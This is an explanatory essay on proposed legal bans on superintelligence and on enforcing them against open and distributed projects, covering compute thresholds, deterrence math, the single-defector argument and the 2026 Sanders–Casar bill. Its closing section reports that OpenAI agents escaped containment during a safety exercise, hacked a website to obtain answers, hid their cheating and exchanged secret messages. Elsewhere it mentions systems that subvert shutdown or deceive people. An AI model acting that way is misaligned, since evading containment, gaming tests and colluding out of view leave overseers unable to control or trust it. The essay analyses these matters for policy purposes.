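# Legal bans on unsafe AGI development and their enforcement against open projects

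## What could be banned, and what makes a project open

Legal bans on unsafe AGI development forbid people to build or run AI systems that lawmakers judge too dangerous. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that matches people across most kinds of cognitive work. Most proposed bans target superintelligence, a system that would surpass people across most of that work. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a law paper, reports that about 68,000 people signed it in late 2025. A bill in the US Congress followed in September 2026.

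Definitions of what to ban differ, and a court would need to know which one applies. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a game-theory paper, defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds people in virtually all economically relevant domains. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favours a halt, uses a stricter definition that requires the system to be substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. A machine that did every paid job far better than people but failed at some kind of puzzle with no economic use would meet the first definition but not the second.

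### Four acts

A law could ban training a model, running it, releasing its weights or publishing research. Training is the long computation that adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to fit large amounts of data. Running a model means using the finished weights to do work. Releasing the weights lets others run and alter the model on their own machines, and publishing research may help others train a better model for less.

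Training is the easiest of these to stop, because it needs the most equipment. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while a cluster of only a few can run it. A law that first applies once the model exists therefore has to police far more machines. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies on many chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages, so a developer who deleted a dangerous model could not prove that every copy was gone. Barnett works at MIRI and wants governments to keep the option of a halt, but the point about copying does not depend on that view.

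Research is the hardest to forbid, but Barnett thinks a halt lasting more than a few months would require some limits on it, because better methods keep reducing the equipment that training needs. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) treats government approval for training models, releasing weights and selling online access as one policy and secrecy rules for research as another, because US courts presume that a ban on publication is unconstitutional.

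### Five legal forms

A ban on training very large models makes such training an offence whatever precautions the developer takes. A conditional ban makes it an offence only where a stated risk is present, so the case depends on evidence about the risk and on who has to supply it. A moratorium is a prohibition that lapses on a set date or once a condition holds. The signers of the 2025 statement want a moratorium that lasts until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly backs the project. They don't name anyone to certify the consensus, and a moratorium is hard to tell from a permanent ban if nobody can certify that its condition holds. The MIRI drafters expect that their own version could last for decades.

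Licensing prohibits an activity by default until an authority approves it. Mark and Scher model this on US regulators. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies an aircraft's design and then, separately, the manufacture of copies. The Food and Drug Administration oversees a drug from the laboratory through clinical trials to monitoring after sale, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission requires one permit to build a reactor and another to operate it. An AI regulator could likewise require one approval for training and another for release.

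Liability forbids nothing in advance but makes the developer pay for harm afterwards. Of the five forms, it burdens honest developers least, but it is a poor fit for the disasters that advocates of a ban have in mind, since a company cannot pay out more than it owns. The forms can also work together. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) surveys several plans, including one that ties licences to the size of the training run and another that combines hard limits on computing with heavier liability for systems that are at once autonomous, general and intelligent.

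*From Slaves to Synths?* raises the common objection that prohibition may only drive a technology underground or offshore, and describes licensing and international oversight as more pragmatic. The objection has force, but it also applies to licensing. A licensing law is a ban for a developer who has no licence and does not want one, and the state has to find and stop that developer just as it would under a prohibition.

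### Three senses of "open"

How easily a state can do so depends on the kind of project, and people call very different projects open.

Some projects are open in the sense that the public knows they exist. A large AI company announces its models, recruits under its own name and has offices at known addresses, so an enforcer knows whom to take to court. The court can order the company to stop, and can penalize its officers or seize its assets if it disobeys.

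An open-weight project publishes its model for anyone to download. Developers often call this open source, a software term for human-readable code under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, introduces the model as "open-source" and then announces the release of its weights. The distinction may matter in court. Mark and Scher expect the First Amendment, the free-speech clause of the US Constitution, to protect the algorithms that engineers write and discuss, but probably not the weights, which nobody reads. An enforcer can target the published file on a particular site. The site can take the file down, but this doesn't remove the copies people have already made.

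In other projects, many owners jointly train one shared model, each lending computers in a different place. The enforcer may find no single operator to sue or site to inspect, and each participant's share may be too small to break any rule by itself.

A project can be open in more than one sense. Moonshot, for example, is a publicly known company that also releases its weights. A government with power over Moonshot can take the company to court as well as pursue the released weights, while other governments can pursue only the weights.

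### Training compute as a stand-in for danger

A ban on training has to apply before there is a model to test, so legislators have turned to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, and the 2026 US bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, uses the same number. An earlier US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

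Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue for using training compute as the measure. More compute tends to produce a more capable model, and a developer who cuts compute while keeping the same methods gets a worse one, so the threshold is hard to evade. Developers can calculate the compute before training starts, and cloud companies, which rent out computers, can check it without seeing trade secrets. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small firms and universities.

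The usual approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here are the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text, roughly words or parts of words, on which it trains. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, explains where the six comes from. The model performs about two operations per parameter to process each token, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. In a "mixture-of-experts" model, only some of the parameters are active in processing each token, and the formula counts only those. If the developer goes through the data more than once, each pass counts again, as the version of the rule in Epoch AI's *Estimation* makes explicit.

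Kimi K2.5 provides a real example. It has 32 billion active parameters. Its developers trained the base model on 15 trillion tokens and then continued with roughly 15 trillion more, which makes 30 trillion. So:

6 × (32 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12) ≈ 5.8 × 10^24

That is below a threshold of 10^25, but by less than a factor of two, and the estimate leaves out some smaller training stages. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, about $7 million for 10^25 operations, the computing would cost about $4 million, excluding staff and failed experiments. The estimate counts only the model's active parameters. If a law counted all 1.04 trillion parameters, the total would be about 1.9 × 10^26 operations, nearly nineteen times the threshold.

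An inspector can check the figure with a second method, multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the time they ran and the share of that speed they achieved, typically 20 to 60 percent. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods usually agree and differ by a factor of two at most. That is accurate enough to decide who must file a report, but more worrying where a prison sentence might depend on it, since doubling the estimate for Kimi K2.5 would put the model over the limit.

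A larger problem is that compute is only loosely related to danger. Heim and Koessler explain that compute predicts how well a model predicts text, which predicts what it can do, which gives some indication of the harm it might cause. Every link is imperfect, and they call compute a "very crude proxy for risk". Three gaps between compute and risk matter most for a ban.

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. On those figures, a developer could match the model in the example a year later with between 10^23 and 1.9 × 10^24 operations. A fixed threshold therefore allows more capable models every year, and legislators must keep lowering it if they want to hold the permitted level of ability constant.

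**Further training of an existing model.** *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how another developer further trained Kimi K2.5, mostly on computer code. Heim and Koessler estimate that this kind of adjustment, which they call fine-tuning, typically uses around 1 percent of the original compute, yet improvements made after the main training run can help a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in that run's compute. A law's drafters must choose whether to add the original compute to the new. Under the European guidelines, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, someone who modifies a model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute.

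A model can do more if it uses more compute when it runs, for example by reasoning for longer or by trying a problem many times and keeping the best answer. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, suggests that an ability that would otherwise take 10^26 operations of training might need only 10^24 if the developer makes up the difference in this way, and finds that none of the main threshold rules covers compute spent on running. But Barnett adds that if dangerous performance also takes very heavy computing when the model runs, it may be possible only in large data centres that a strict regime would already be monitoring.

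Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve closer tests. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) says more bluntly that compute thresholds should not define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead. A ban on training above a fixed number of operations would use them that way. A limit of 10^25 would have outlawed Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model that Meta trained with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations and released in 2024. The best defence of such a ban draws on Barnett's argument about copies. If a dangerous model is nearly impossible to take back, a test after training comes too late, and a crude measure that works beforehand may be better than a precise one that does not. How crude a measure to accept depends on how dangerous one thinks the next model is, and people disagree about that.

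### What an enforcer can act on

A government can enforce a law against a project through its researchers, its executives and any staff willing to report a breach. Barnett notes that relatively few researchers can advance the most capable models, so a government might notice if several of them disappeared to work on a secret project. Companies can also lose licences, contracts and assets.

Chips are the most promising physical target, since a handful of factories make virtually all the advanced ones. Most of their computing power is in a fairly small number of large data centres, which inspectors can find and visit. Cloud companies could check who their large customers are, much as banks do, and Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators also watch for models that perform suspiciously well for their declared compute. Hosting sites matter for open weights. Moonshot, for example, distributes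 Kimi K2.5 through Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Investments, chip orders and cloud bills also leave financial records, though Barnett warns that smuggled chips may not appear in them.

Most of these points of control work best against a large company and least well against a scattered group using hardware its members already own. Enforcement against such a group depends largely on deterrence.

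In its simplest form, deterrence is the chance of being caught multiplied by the penalty. Someone who faces a 50 percent chance of a $1 billion fine expects to lose $500 million, and will hold back if they expect to gain less than that from the forbidden act. But if the same person sees a one-in-ten chance of building a business worth $100 billion, the expected gain is $10 billion, twenty times the expected fine. Even if detection were certain, the expected gain would still be ten times the fine. These numbers are invented, but a mismatch like this is plausible. Barnett observes that AI companies select leaders who believe in the benefits of advanced AI, and that those leaders probably expect enormous personal rewards.

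Deterrence is weaker still against people who don't believe the danger is real. Someone who thinks a project could kill them has a reason to stop even without the threat of punishment, while someone who doesn't weighs only the fine or prison term against what they hope to gain. Longer sentences help a little, but only if the person expects to be caught and expects the state to still be able to punish them after they succeed, whereas taking away the chips works whatever the person believes.

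## The argument that a ban fails unless everyone complies

Some people will break a ban whatever the penalty, and if one success can cause a global disaster, stopping most of them is not enough. This objection is at least twenty years old. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI who now campaigns for a ban, was one of the people who made it. His chapter *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), drafted in 2006, sorts strategies for reducing such dangers by how much cooperation they need.

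A local strategy needs only one group with enough talent, determination and money to finish a particular task. A majoritarian strategy needs the cooperation of most members of a large body, such as a country's voters or the member states of the United Nations. A unanimous strategy needs everyone, so an individual or a small group can make it fail. Yudkowsky thought unanimous strategies unworkable and noted that people proposed them anyway. Under this scheme, speeding up a good technology takes a local strategy, slowing down a bad one takes a difficult majoritarian strategy, and halting a bad one tends to require "an impossible unanimous strategy".

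The argument assumes that one AI could kill everyone and that no other AI could prevent it. If so, researchers who keep building AIs will eventually build one that does. But if no single AI can do catastrophic damage, and safe AIs can protect people from a few dangerous ones, ordinary law may be enough. Legislators could require researchers to report their safety plans and penalize those whose systems cause harm, and society would survive the cases they missed. Yudkowsky insisted that we can't choose which of these situations we are in, any more than we can choose the speed of light.

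In 2006 he considered a third possibility more likely, in which the first AI to pass some threshold of ability would determine whether the outcome was good or bad. This favored a local strategy of building a safe AI before anyone built a dangerous one. He also thought raising a hundred million dollars would be far easier than bringing about global political change.

The argument conflates agreement with compliance, which makes it less decisive than it seems. A majority can pass a ban and enforce it on a minority that never agreed, as with laws against murder, even if compliance has to be close to universal. A treaty against a polluting gas can survive some cheating, since a little illegal gas does a little damage. On Yudkowsky's premise, a ban on AGI could survive very few violations.

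### Early proposals to outlaw AGI

In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed existing proposals and found that most writers rejected giving up AGI altogether. The idea of giving it up dates back at least to the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler, who wanted an immediate war to the death against machines. In a much-discussed article in 2000, Sun Microsystems co-founder Bill Joy suggested that people might have to give up at least some AGI research, along with some work in nanotechnology and genetics. The inventor Ray Kurzweil opposed broad relinquishment but could accept bans on particular dangerous aspects of a technology while general work on it continued.

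A few writers considered a legal ban on AGI. Weng and colleagues worried more about values than survival. They expected AGI to force a human-centred society to make room for the values of robots, and considered a ban that would be permanent or last until someone found a way to settle the conflict. Bill McKibben, an environmental writer whose main subject was genetic engineering, wanted AGI research stopped and offered historical precedents. China gave up seafaring in the 1400s, and Japan gave up firearms in the 1600s. More recently, Western countries had turned away from the pesticide DDT, CFCs and genetically modified crops.

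Sotala and Yampolskiy were not persuaded by these precedents. They noted that China now has a navy, Japan fought in the Second World War, and American farmers grow genetically modified crops on a large scale. DDT and CFCs had reasonable substitutes, but AGI probably doesn't. These are good objections to a permanent ban but weaker objections to a moratorium. Japan may have done without guns for two centuries, and a delay that long would satisfy almost anyone who wants time for safety research. But Japan's isolation ended when foreign warships arrived, which is roughly what Yudkowsky's argument would predict.

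The sociologist James Hughes made the usual objection that a ban drives work abroad. He also thought the ban on biological weapons was a poor precedent, because no country gave up peaceful biotechnology such as vaccine research, while nobody can draw a clear line between safe and dangerous work on AGI. Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher, expected the disagreement over whether to build AGI to end in open war.

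Two other writers wanted to restrict hardware. Anthony Berglas proposed outlawing the production of more powerful processors and destroying existing ones, but later told Sotala and Yampolskiy that he no longer believed anyone could prevent AGI. Gwern Branwen, an independent researcher, observed that progress in chips depends on a small number of expensive factories, which regulators can easily find and nobody can build in secret. Recent proposals for a ban rely heavily on this point, which the survey covers in a single sentence.

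Sotala and Yampolskiy concluded that proposals for relinquishment were not viable. They thought relinquishment had the same problems as regulation, only worse, and they knew of no general-purpose technology comparable to AGI that people had given up for good. But they supported regulation, mainly because they considered an arms race one of the worst possible outcomes. Their category of regulation included a treaty proposed by Grant Wilson, under which expert concern could trigger a temporary prohibition. Their conclusion against abandoning AGI forever therefore applies much less to a moratorium, which is what the signers of the 2025 statement want.

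They also reported a common view that a country could hide an AGI project more easily than a nuclear weapons programme, though they suspected that cutting-edge research would need investments large enough to notice. So far their suspicion looks right, given how many chips a leading model requires.

### How many projects could defect

A short calculation helps to show what the argument depends on. Suppose that N projects are able to break the ban and build a superintelligence, and that each of them does so in a given year with probability d, independently of the rest. The chance that none does is:

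(1 − d)^N

If d is 2 percent, the chance of a safe year is about 90 percent with 5 such projects and 0.004 percent with 500. The 2 percent is invented, but the gap would be large for any plausible value of d.

Enforcement can therefore work by keeping N, the number of capable projects, small as well as by lowering d, the chance that each one defects. When d is small, the result depends roughly on the product of N and d, so cutting the number of capable projects from 500 to 5 helps about as much as making each of the 500 a hundred times less likely to defect. Cutting the number is probably easier, because a government that controls the supply of chips can do it without changing anyone's mind.

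The formula counts every attempt as a success, as the 2006 argument more or less did. But a project needs time to assemble chips and train a model, and an enforcer may find it first. If enforcers stop nine attempts in ten, the effective yearly chance falls from 2 percent to 0.2 percent. The total risk still grows with time, because over T years the exponent becomes N × T.

| Projects able to defect | Yearly chance that each succeeds | Chance of no success in 1 year | Chance of no success in 20 years |
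|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 90% | 13% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 99% | 82% |
| 500 | 2% | 0.004% | practically zero |
| 500 | 0.2% | 37% | practically zero |

A ban that has to last for decades, as the MIRI drafters expect of theirs, therefore needs both few capable projects and good detection. But even in the top row, with 5 projects at 2 percent, the first success still takes about ten years on average. That delay could matter a great deal to people who want a moratorium so that safety research can catch up.

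N is small now because so many chips are needed, but it will grow as better methods require fewer, unless enforcers keep tightening the limits. Yudkowsky joked in the 2006 draft that, by a "Moore's Law" of mad science, the IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

The assumption of independence fails in several ways, with different effects. Projects respond to the same events, such as the discovery of a cheaper training method or the collapse of a treaty. Suppose that in nine years out of ten nobody is tempted, and in the tenth each project defects with probability 20 percent. Each project's average chance of defecting in a year is still 2 percent, but the chance that 500 projects all comply in a given year is now about 90 percent instead of 0.004 percent. When the ban does fail, however, enforcers may face a hundred violations at once.

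James Miller, an economist whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, argued that the more developers there are, the more risk each will take, because each expects somebody else to take the risk first. If so, d rises with N, and the formula underestimates the danger when there are many developers. Suspicion could have this effect even if nobody has broken the rules.

Projects also replace one another. If a government shuts down one company, its researchers find other jobs and its competitors buy the chips it would have bought, so the danger hardly changes. The number of separate groups that could gather enough chips for a dangerous training run is therefore a better measure of N than the number of companies.

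### From a six-month pause to a worldwide halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter that asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The signers wanted all key developers to take part, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. No leading company announced a pause. The letter was a voluntary request, so it came close to the kind of plan that Yudkowsky had called unworkable, since any company that stopped alone would fall behind.

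Yudkowsky thought the letter asked for too little. Later that month he argued in *TIME* for an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would track every specialised chip sold and would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title is close to the 2006 premise that a single defector is enough, but Yudkowsky and Soares use it to argue for an international ban.

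The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 won support for prohibition from a much wider group. Its signers make a stronger demand than the 2023 letter did, since they set no date for lifting the ban, but a narrower one, since they target superintelligence instead of the next model. They offer no plan for enforcing the ban. Yudkowsky discussed enforcement at length in April 2026.

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, still holds that a ban must work everywhere. If data centres were legal only in Iceland, he writes, developers could build a fatal system there. When politicians asked him about a proposed national ban on new data centres, he replied that a superintelligence could kill people just as easily from a data centre abroad. The politicians later added a ban on exporting chips to countries without similar rules. He also doesn't expect partial success to save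 lives in proportion. He argues that shutting down 5 percent of AI research would only postpone the same outcome, whereas closing one coal plant makes the world slightly cooler. He uses the same reasoning to argue against private violence, since an attack on one company or executive leaves every other project running.

He no longer accepts that universal compliance is impossible. He would gather the specialised chips into a limited number of data centres under international supervision, which MIRI's draft treaty describes in detail, and would have states back the rule with force. He cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to slow the spread of the bomb despite their hostility, because neither wanted a nuclear war, although some people in the 1940s and 1950s had thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from acquiring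 it.

This amounts to an answer to the 2006 argument, although Yudkowsky's post doesn't mention it. He has kept the premise about a single defector but replaced voluntary unanimity with coercion by a coalition. In 2006 he hoped for a local strategy, in which someone would build a safe AI first, but he now writes that humanity doesn't know how to build one. If that strategy is unavailable, a difficult ban can be the best option left, even for someone who hasn't become much more optimistic about bans.

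I would call the answer incomplete, however, if the nuclear precedent is meant to carry it.

The non-proliferation regime slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but did not stop it. India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested bombs after the main treaty took effect in 1970. In the 2006 draft's terms, this is a success for a majoritarian strategy of slowing a technology down. The world has survived those new nuclear powers, but on Yudkowsky's premise it would not survive even one new builder of superintelligence. The precedent supports the claim that states can keep N and d low for decades, but it does not show whether they can keep them low enough.

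Force also can't secure every state's compliance. Yudkowsky's example of a defector is North Korea, which he would warn and then, if diplomacy failed, strike with conventional weapons. Nobody could credibly threaten the United States or China in that way. Force therefore reduces the group that must comply voluntarily from everyone on Earth to the few states that no one can coerce, but the ban still needs all of those states. If two of them each had a 2 percent chance of leaving each year, the chance that both would remain after twenty years would be about 45 percent. This calculation treats their choices as independent, which they would hardly be, since each has a reason to stay only while the other does.

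The falling cost of training is a harder problem for his position, because supervising large data centres does little to stop a project that can train without one. People who reject the single-defector premise can accept a ban that some projects evade, but they also have less reason to want a ban.

Politicians still have to pass a ban, and Kuperman (2026) argues in *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, a reply to Yudkowsky's post, that they won't adopt anything so ambitious without a movement that threatens their re-election. Yudkowsky had warned in 2006 that majoritarian strategies take decades and that most movements fail. Public support doesn't guarantee legislation either. Kuperman points out that marijuana remains illegal under federal law even though most Americans have favoured legalising it since 2013.

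## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and impose a moratorium on work on other very large models. A licensing system would replace the moratorium once a new government department was ready to run it.

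### How the bill would work

The moratorium would be the first part of the Act to affect companies. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, reports that it would start immediately and cover "advanced" systems, which the sponsors define as those trained with 10^25 or more operations. It would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules.

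This condition is easier to check than the scientific consensus in the 2025 statement, but it depends on politicians. The president nominates the department's head, the Senate confirms the nominee, and Congress funds the staff. The Department of Homeland Security opened in March 2003, a few months after Congress created it, but it took over 22 existing agencies, whereas a Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to hire many of its experts, probably from the companies it regulates. A president who disliked the law could end the moratorium sooner by appointing friends of the industry to issue weak rules than by leaving posts empty, which would prolong it.

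After the moratorium, Stan reports, a company would need a charter from the department to develop or sell such systems. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public. Between those steps, according to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the short summary Sanders and Casar published with the announcement, the department would monitor systems for dangerous capabilities, such as subverting shutdown commands and carrying out unauthorized cyberattacks, and supervise the removal of those capabilities. If somebody built a superintelligence anyway, the department would supervise its destruction.

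A person who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to existing ones for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company would face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which MeriTalk, a publication on government technology, describes as forced dissolution and the loss of the company's charter.

Dissolution is a severe threat to a company with a lot to lose, but a much smaller one to a company set up for a single project. If enforcers caught half of all violators, a company worth $1 trillion would lose $500 billion on average by breaking the law. A shell company with $10 million, enough for a run of 10^25 operations at Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, would lose $5 million on average. Volunteers who pool their own computers may have no company to dissolve. Prison would then be the only penalty they faced, and prosecutors would first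 have to identify them.

### Defining superintelligence

The sponsors' documents differ on what the bill forbids. Sanders and Casar's summary defines superintelligence as a system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, released the same day by the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, refers to systems that "surpass" human intelligence. According to Stan, the bill text also requires that a system exceed human performance, rather than just match it, in most domains or tasks. The Associated Press story on the unveiling, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026), likewise uses "exceeds".

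Under the definition in the summary, the act would ban AGI as well as superintelligence, since a system that equals people would meet it. The later wording seems meant to avoid this, but its effect depends on which people the law uses for comparison, which the summary does not specify.

Imagine a court that tests a model on 100 tasks. Compared with an average adult, the model does better on 90, equally well on 5 and worse on 5. Compared with the best specialist in each task, it does better on 40, equally well on 15 and worse on 45. If the law applies to a model that passes on more than half the tasks, the results are:

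| Wording | Compared with an average adult | Compared with the best specialist |
|---|---|---|
| "Match or exceed" | 95 tasks: illegal | 55 tasks: illegal |
| "Exceed" | 90 tasks: illegal | 40 tasks: legal |

With these invented scores, the change of wording takes the model outside the ban only if the court compares the model with specialists. The choice of tasks matters just as much, because the verdict would be different if the list had fifty kinds of programming and one of childcare than if it had the reverse.

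OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day the bill was announced, and its president, Greg Brockman, said that the model could qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If it does qualify in the usual sense of the term, it matches people across most cognitive work, and the bill's "match or exceed" wording would outlaw a product already on the market.

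Under the "exceed" wording, a prosecutor who could compare GPT-6 Astra with an average adult would still have a strong case. Leading models already do much written work in law, medicine and programming better than a person without training in those fields. A prosecutor who had to compare it with specialists would need evidence that it outperforms them in most fields, which Brockman did not claim. Either comparison could also change if the court counts speed as part of performance, because a model that writes an average report in one minute would then exceed a person who needs a day.

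Other definitions would cover fewer existing models. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes superintelligence as a system that exceeds the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) paraphrases the signers of the 2025 statement as wanting to prohibit AI "vastly more capable than humans". GPT-6 Astra probably meets neither definition. But someone who thinks the first superintelligence could be fatal has a reason to prefer a definition that applies too early.

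An early definition leaves the law open to challenge in court. US judges can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and the phrase "most domains or tasks" gives developers little guidance. Congress could have the department publish a list of tests, with a human score as the limit on each. Developers would then know what the law forbids, but they could also train a model to score just below the limit.

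The bill's second definition covers systems that can plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity, including, according to the summary, "by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government". Cappelletti reports that the bill text also covers the destruction of humanity. This definition is closer than the first to what the bill's supporters fear. Because it requires no comparison with people, a system that was unusually good at designing viruses and breaking into computers might meet it even if it were worse than people at most other things.

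Proving that a system could overthrow a government would be harder, because nobody can test this by letting it try. Prosecutors would have to rely on simulations and narrower tests, such as tests of hacking or persuasion, and experts would disagree about how well the results predict a real attempt. The word "undermining" is also vague. A model that can mass-produce political lies arguably undermines a government, but a court would probably read the word as an example of disempowering humanity and require something much worse.

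Roll Call also reports a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify the system's own functions. Stan, however, describes self-modification as a warning sign, which would be a far weaker rule. The documents of 3 September are similarly inconsistent. In the press release, the ban covers systems that can subvert shutdown commands, while in the summary the department supervises the removal of that ability.

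If precursors are illegal, the bill probably outlaws the leading models of 2026 however Congress defines superintelligence. A chatbot that can play a bluffing game can deceive people, and Scientific American reports that leading models can already write and refine their own software. If the department only has to watch for these traits, existing models could stay in use while regulators decided which ones showed them too strongly. The *UK ASI Draft Bill*, written by the campaign group ControlAI, falls between these two approaches. It would prohibit superintelligence but "monitor and restrict" its precursors.

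### Open weights, universities and intent

According to Sanders and Casar's summary, the act forbids any "person or entity" to develop or deploy superintelligence. The summary lists no exception for universities or for developers who give their models away. The ban also covers any system that someone can "easily" modify to reach superintelligence.

The word "easily" could make the Act stricter for open-weight models, because anyone can retrain them, while a company that keeps its weights private decides who may retrain its model. A court that considered how easily outsiders could modify a model might allow a private model and forbid an identical published one. Retraining is also fairly cheap. Heim and Koessler estimate that it typically takes about 1 percent of the original compute, which for Llama 3.1 405B would be 3.8 × 10^23 operations. At their 2024 prices, that would cost roughly $270,000,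 which a small company could afford.

The compute threshold would not affect most university projects that train a model from scratch, but it might affect those that build on an existing model. If the threshold of 10^25 operations counts all the training a system has received, a laboratory that downloads Llama 3.1 405B and retrains it slightly is working on an advanced system and would have to stop during the moratorium. It could keep working with Kimi K2.5, which by the earlier estimate is about 4.2 × 10^24 operations below the threshold.

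A strict reading would also stop companies from removing dangerous abilities from their existing models, because this usually requires further training. The sponsors want the department to supervise such removals. An exemption for small modifications, like the one-third rule in the European guidelines, would solve both problems. Regulators would then have to add up successive modifications so that a developer couldn't qualify by splitting a large one into several small ones.

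According to the summary, the criminal penalties apply to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans. In American law, an attempt normally requires intent to commit the crime. It is less clear what would happen to a developer who built a forbidden system by accident, which is possible because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do before training it.

US courts usually presume that Congress does not want to imprison people who were unaware of the facts that made their conduct criminal. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove that a man with an unregistered machine gun knew his rifle could fire automatically, partly because the penalty was severe, at up to ten years in prison. The maximum in the Sanders–Casar bill is twice as long, so a court might well require proof that the developer knew about the model's forbidden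 abilities.

Such a rule would protect honest mistakes, but it would also reward developers who avoided testing. The department's monitoring would largely solve this problem for companies with charters, since a company that has received its test results cannot claim it didn't know them. An anonymous project without a charter could still claim that it never tested the model.

### Other bills in Congress

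Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had proposed a more cautious law a year earlier. Their *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) would have the Secretary of Energy set up a programme to evaluate advanced AI. The programme would cover systems trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill. Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10^25, so only the moratorium would cover it.

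Hawley and Blumenthal also use the phrase "match or exceed", but their definition is narrower than the one in Sanders and Casar's first summary because it adds other conditions. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the programme would focus most on systems that match or exceed people in most fields, work for long periods without supervision and might rewrite themselves to escape human control. A chatbot that matches people but works only when asked a question would not meet all of these conditions.

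The penalty is a fine of at least $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A leading AI company could treat that as a business expense, but it could not absorb being dissolved. The senators contemplate stronger measures later, including nationalisation. Their bill would collect evidence first and leave a ban to a future Congress, while Sanders and Casar would stop the work first and write the detailed rules afterwards. The choice between them depends largely on how soon one expects a system that nobody can recall.

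Sanders had also tried to limit the supply of computing power with S. 4214, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate in March 2026. The bill would halt the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from the dangers of AI. Inspectors could enforce this moratorium by checking for construction, without having to define superintelligence. But developers could still train dangerous models in existing data centres, and the moratorium would delay new data centres that had nothing to do with such models.

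A fourth proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would formally establish the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation within the Department of Commerce, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section*. The draft defines independent verification organizations and "acceptable levels" of catastrophic risk mitigation, the latter implying that developers may take some risk. It also defines "material modification" and "substantial modification", which could help a regulator decide when a retrained model needs a new review.

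The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a licensing law in 2024 that would have sorted AI systems into levels of concern and required permits for the more dangerous ones. The charter system in the Sanders–Casar bill is broadly similar, but the group's draft did not begin with a general moratorium.

### The July incident and the companies' pledges

Sanders and Casar could point to a recent accident at OpenAI. In July 2026 the public learned that more than a thousand of the company's AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped containment during a safety exercise. Axios reports that the agents hacked Hugging Face to find the answers to an assignment and tried to hide the cheating and their coordination. Sanders's office says that the agents sent one another tens of thousands of secret messages and that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach.

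This is good evidence that OpenAI's supervision was poor. It is weaker evidence for a permanent ban on superintelligence, because there is no sign that the agents surpassed people at most cognitive work. A law that applied only to superintelligence would not have covered them. The department's monitoring might have helped, as might a strict rule against systems that deceive people.

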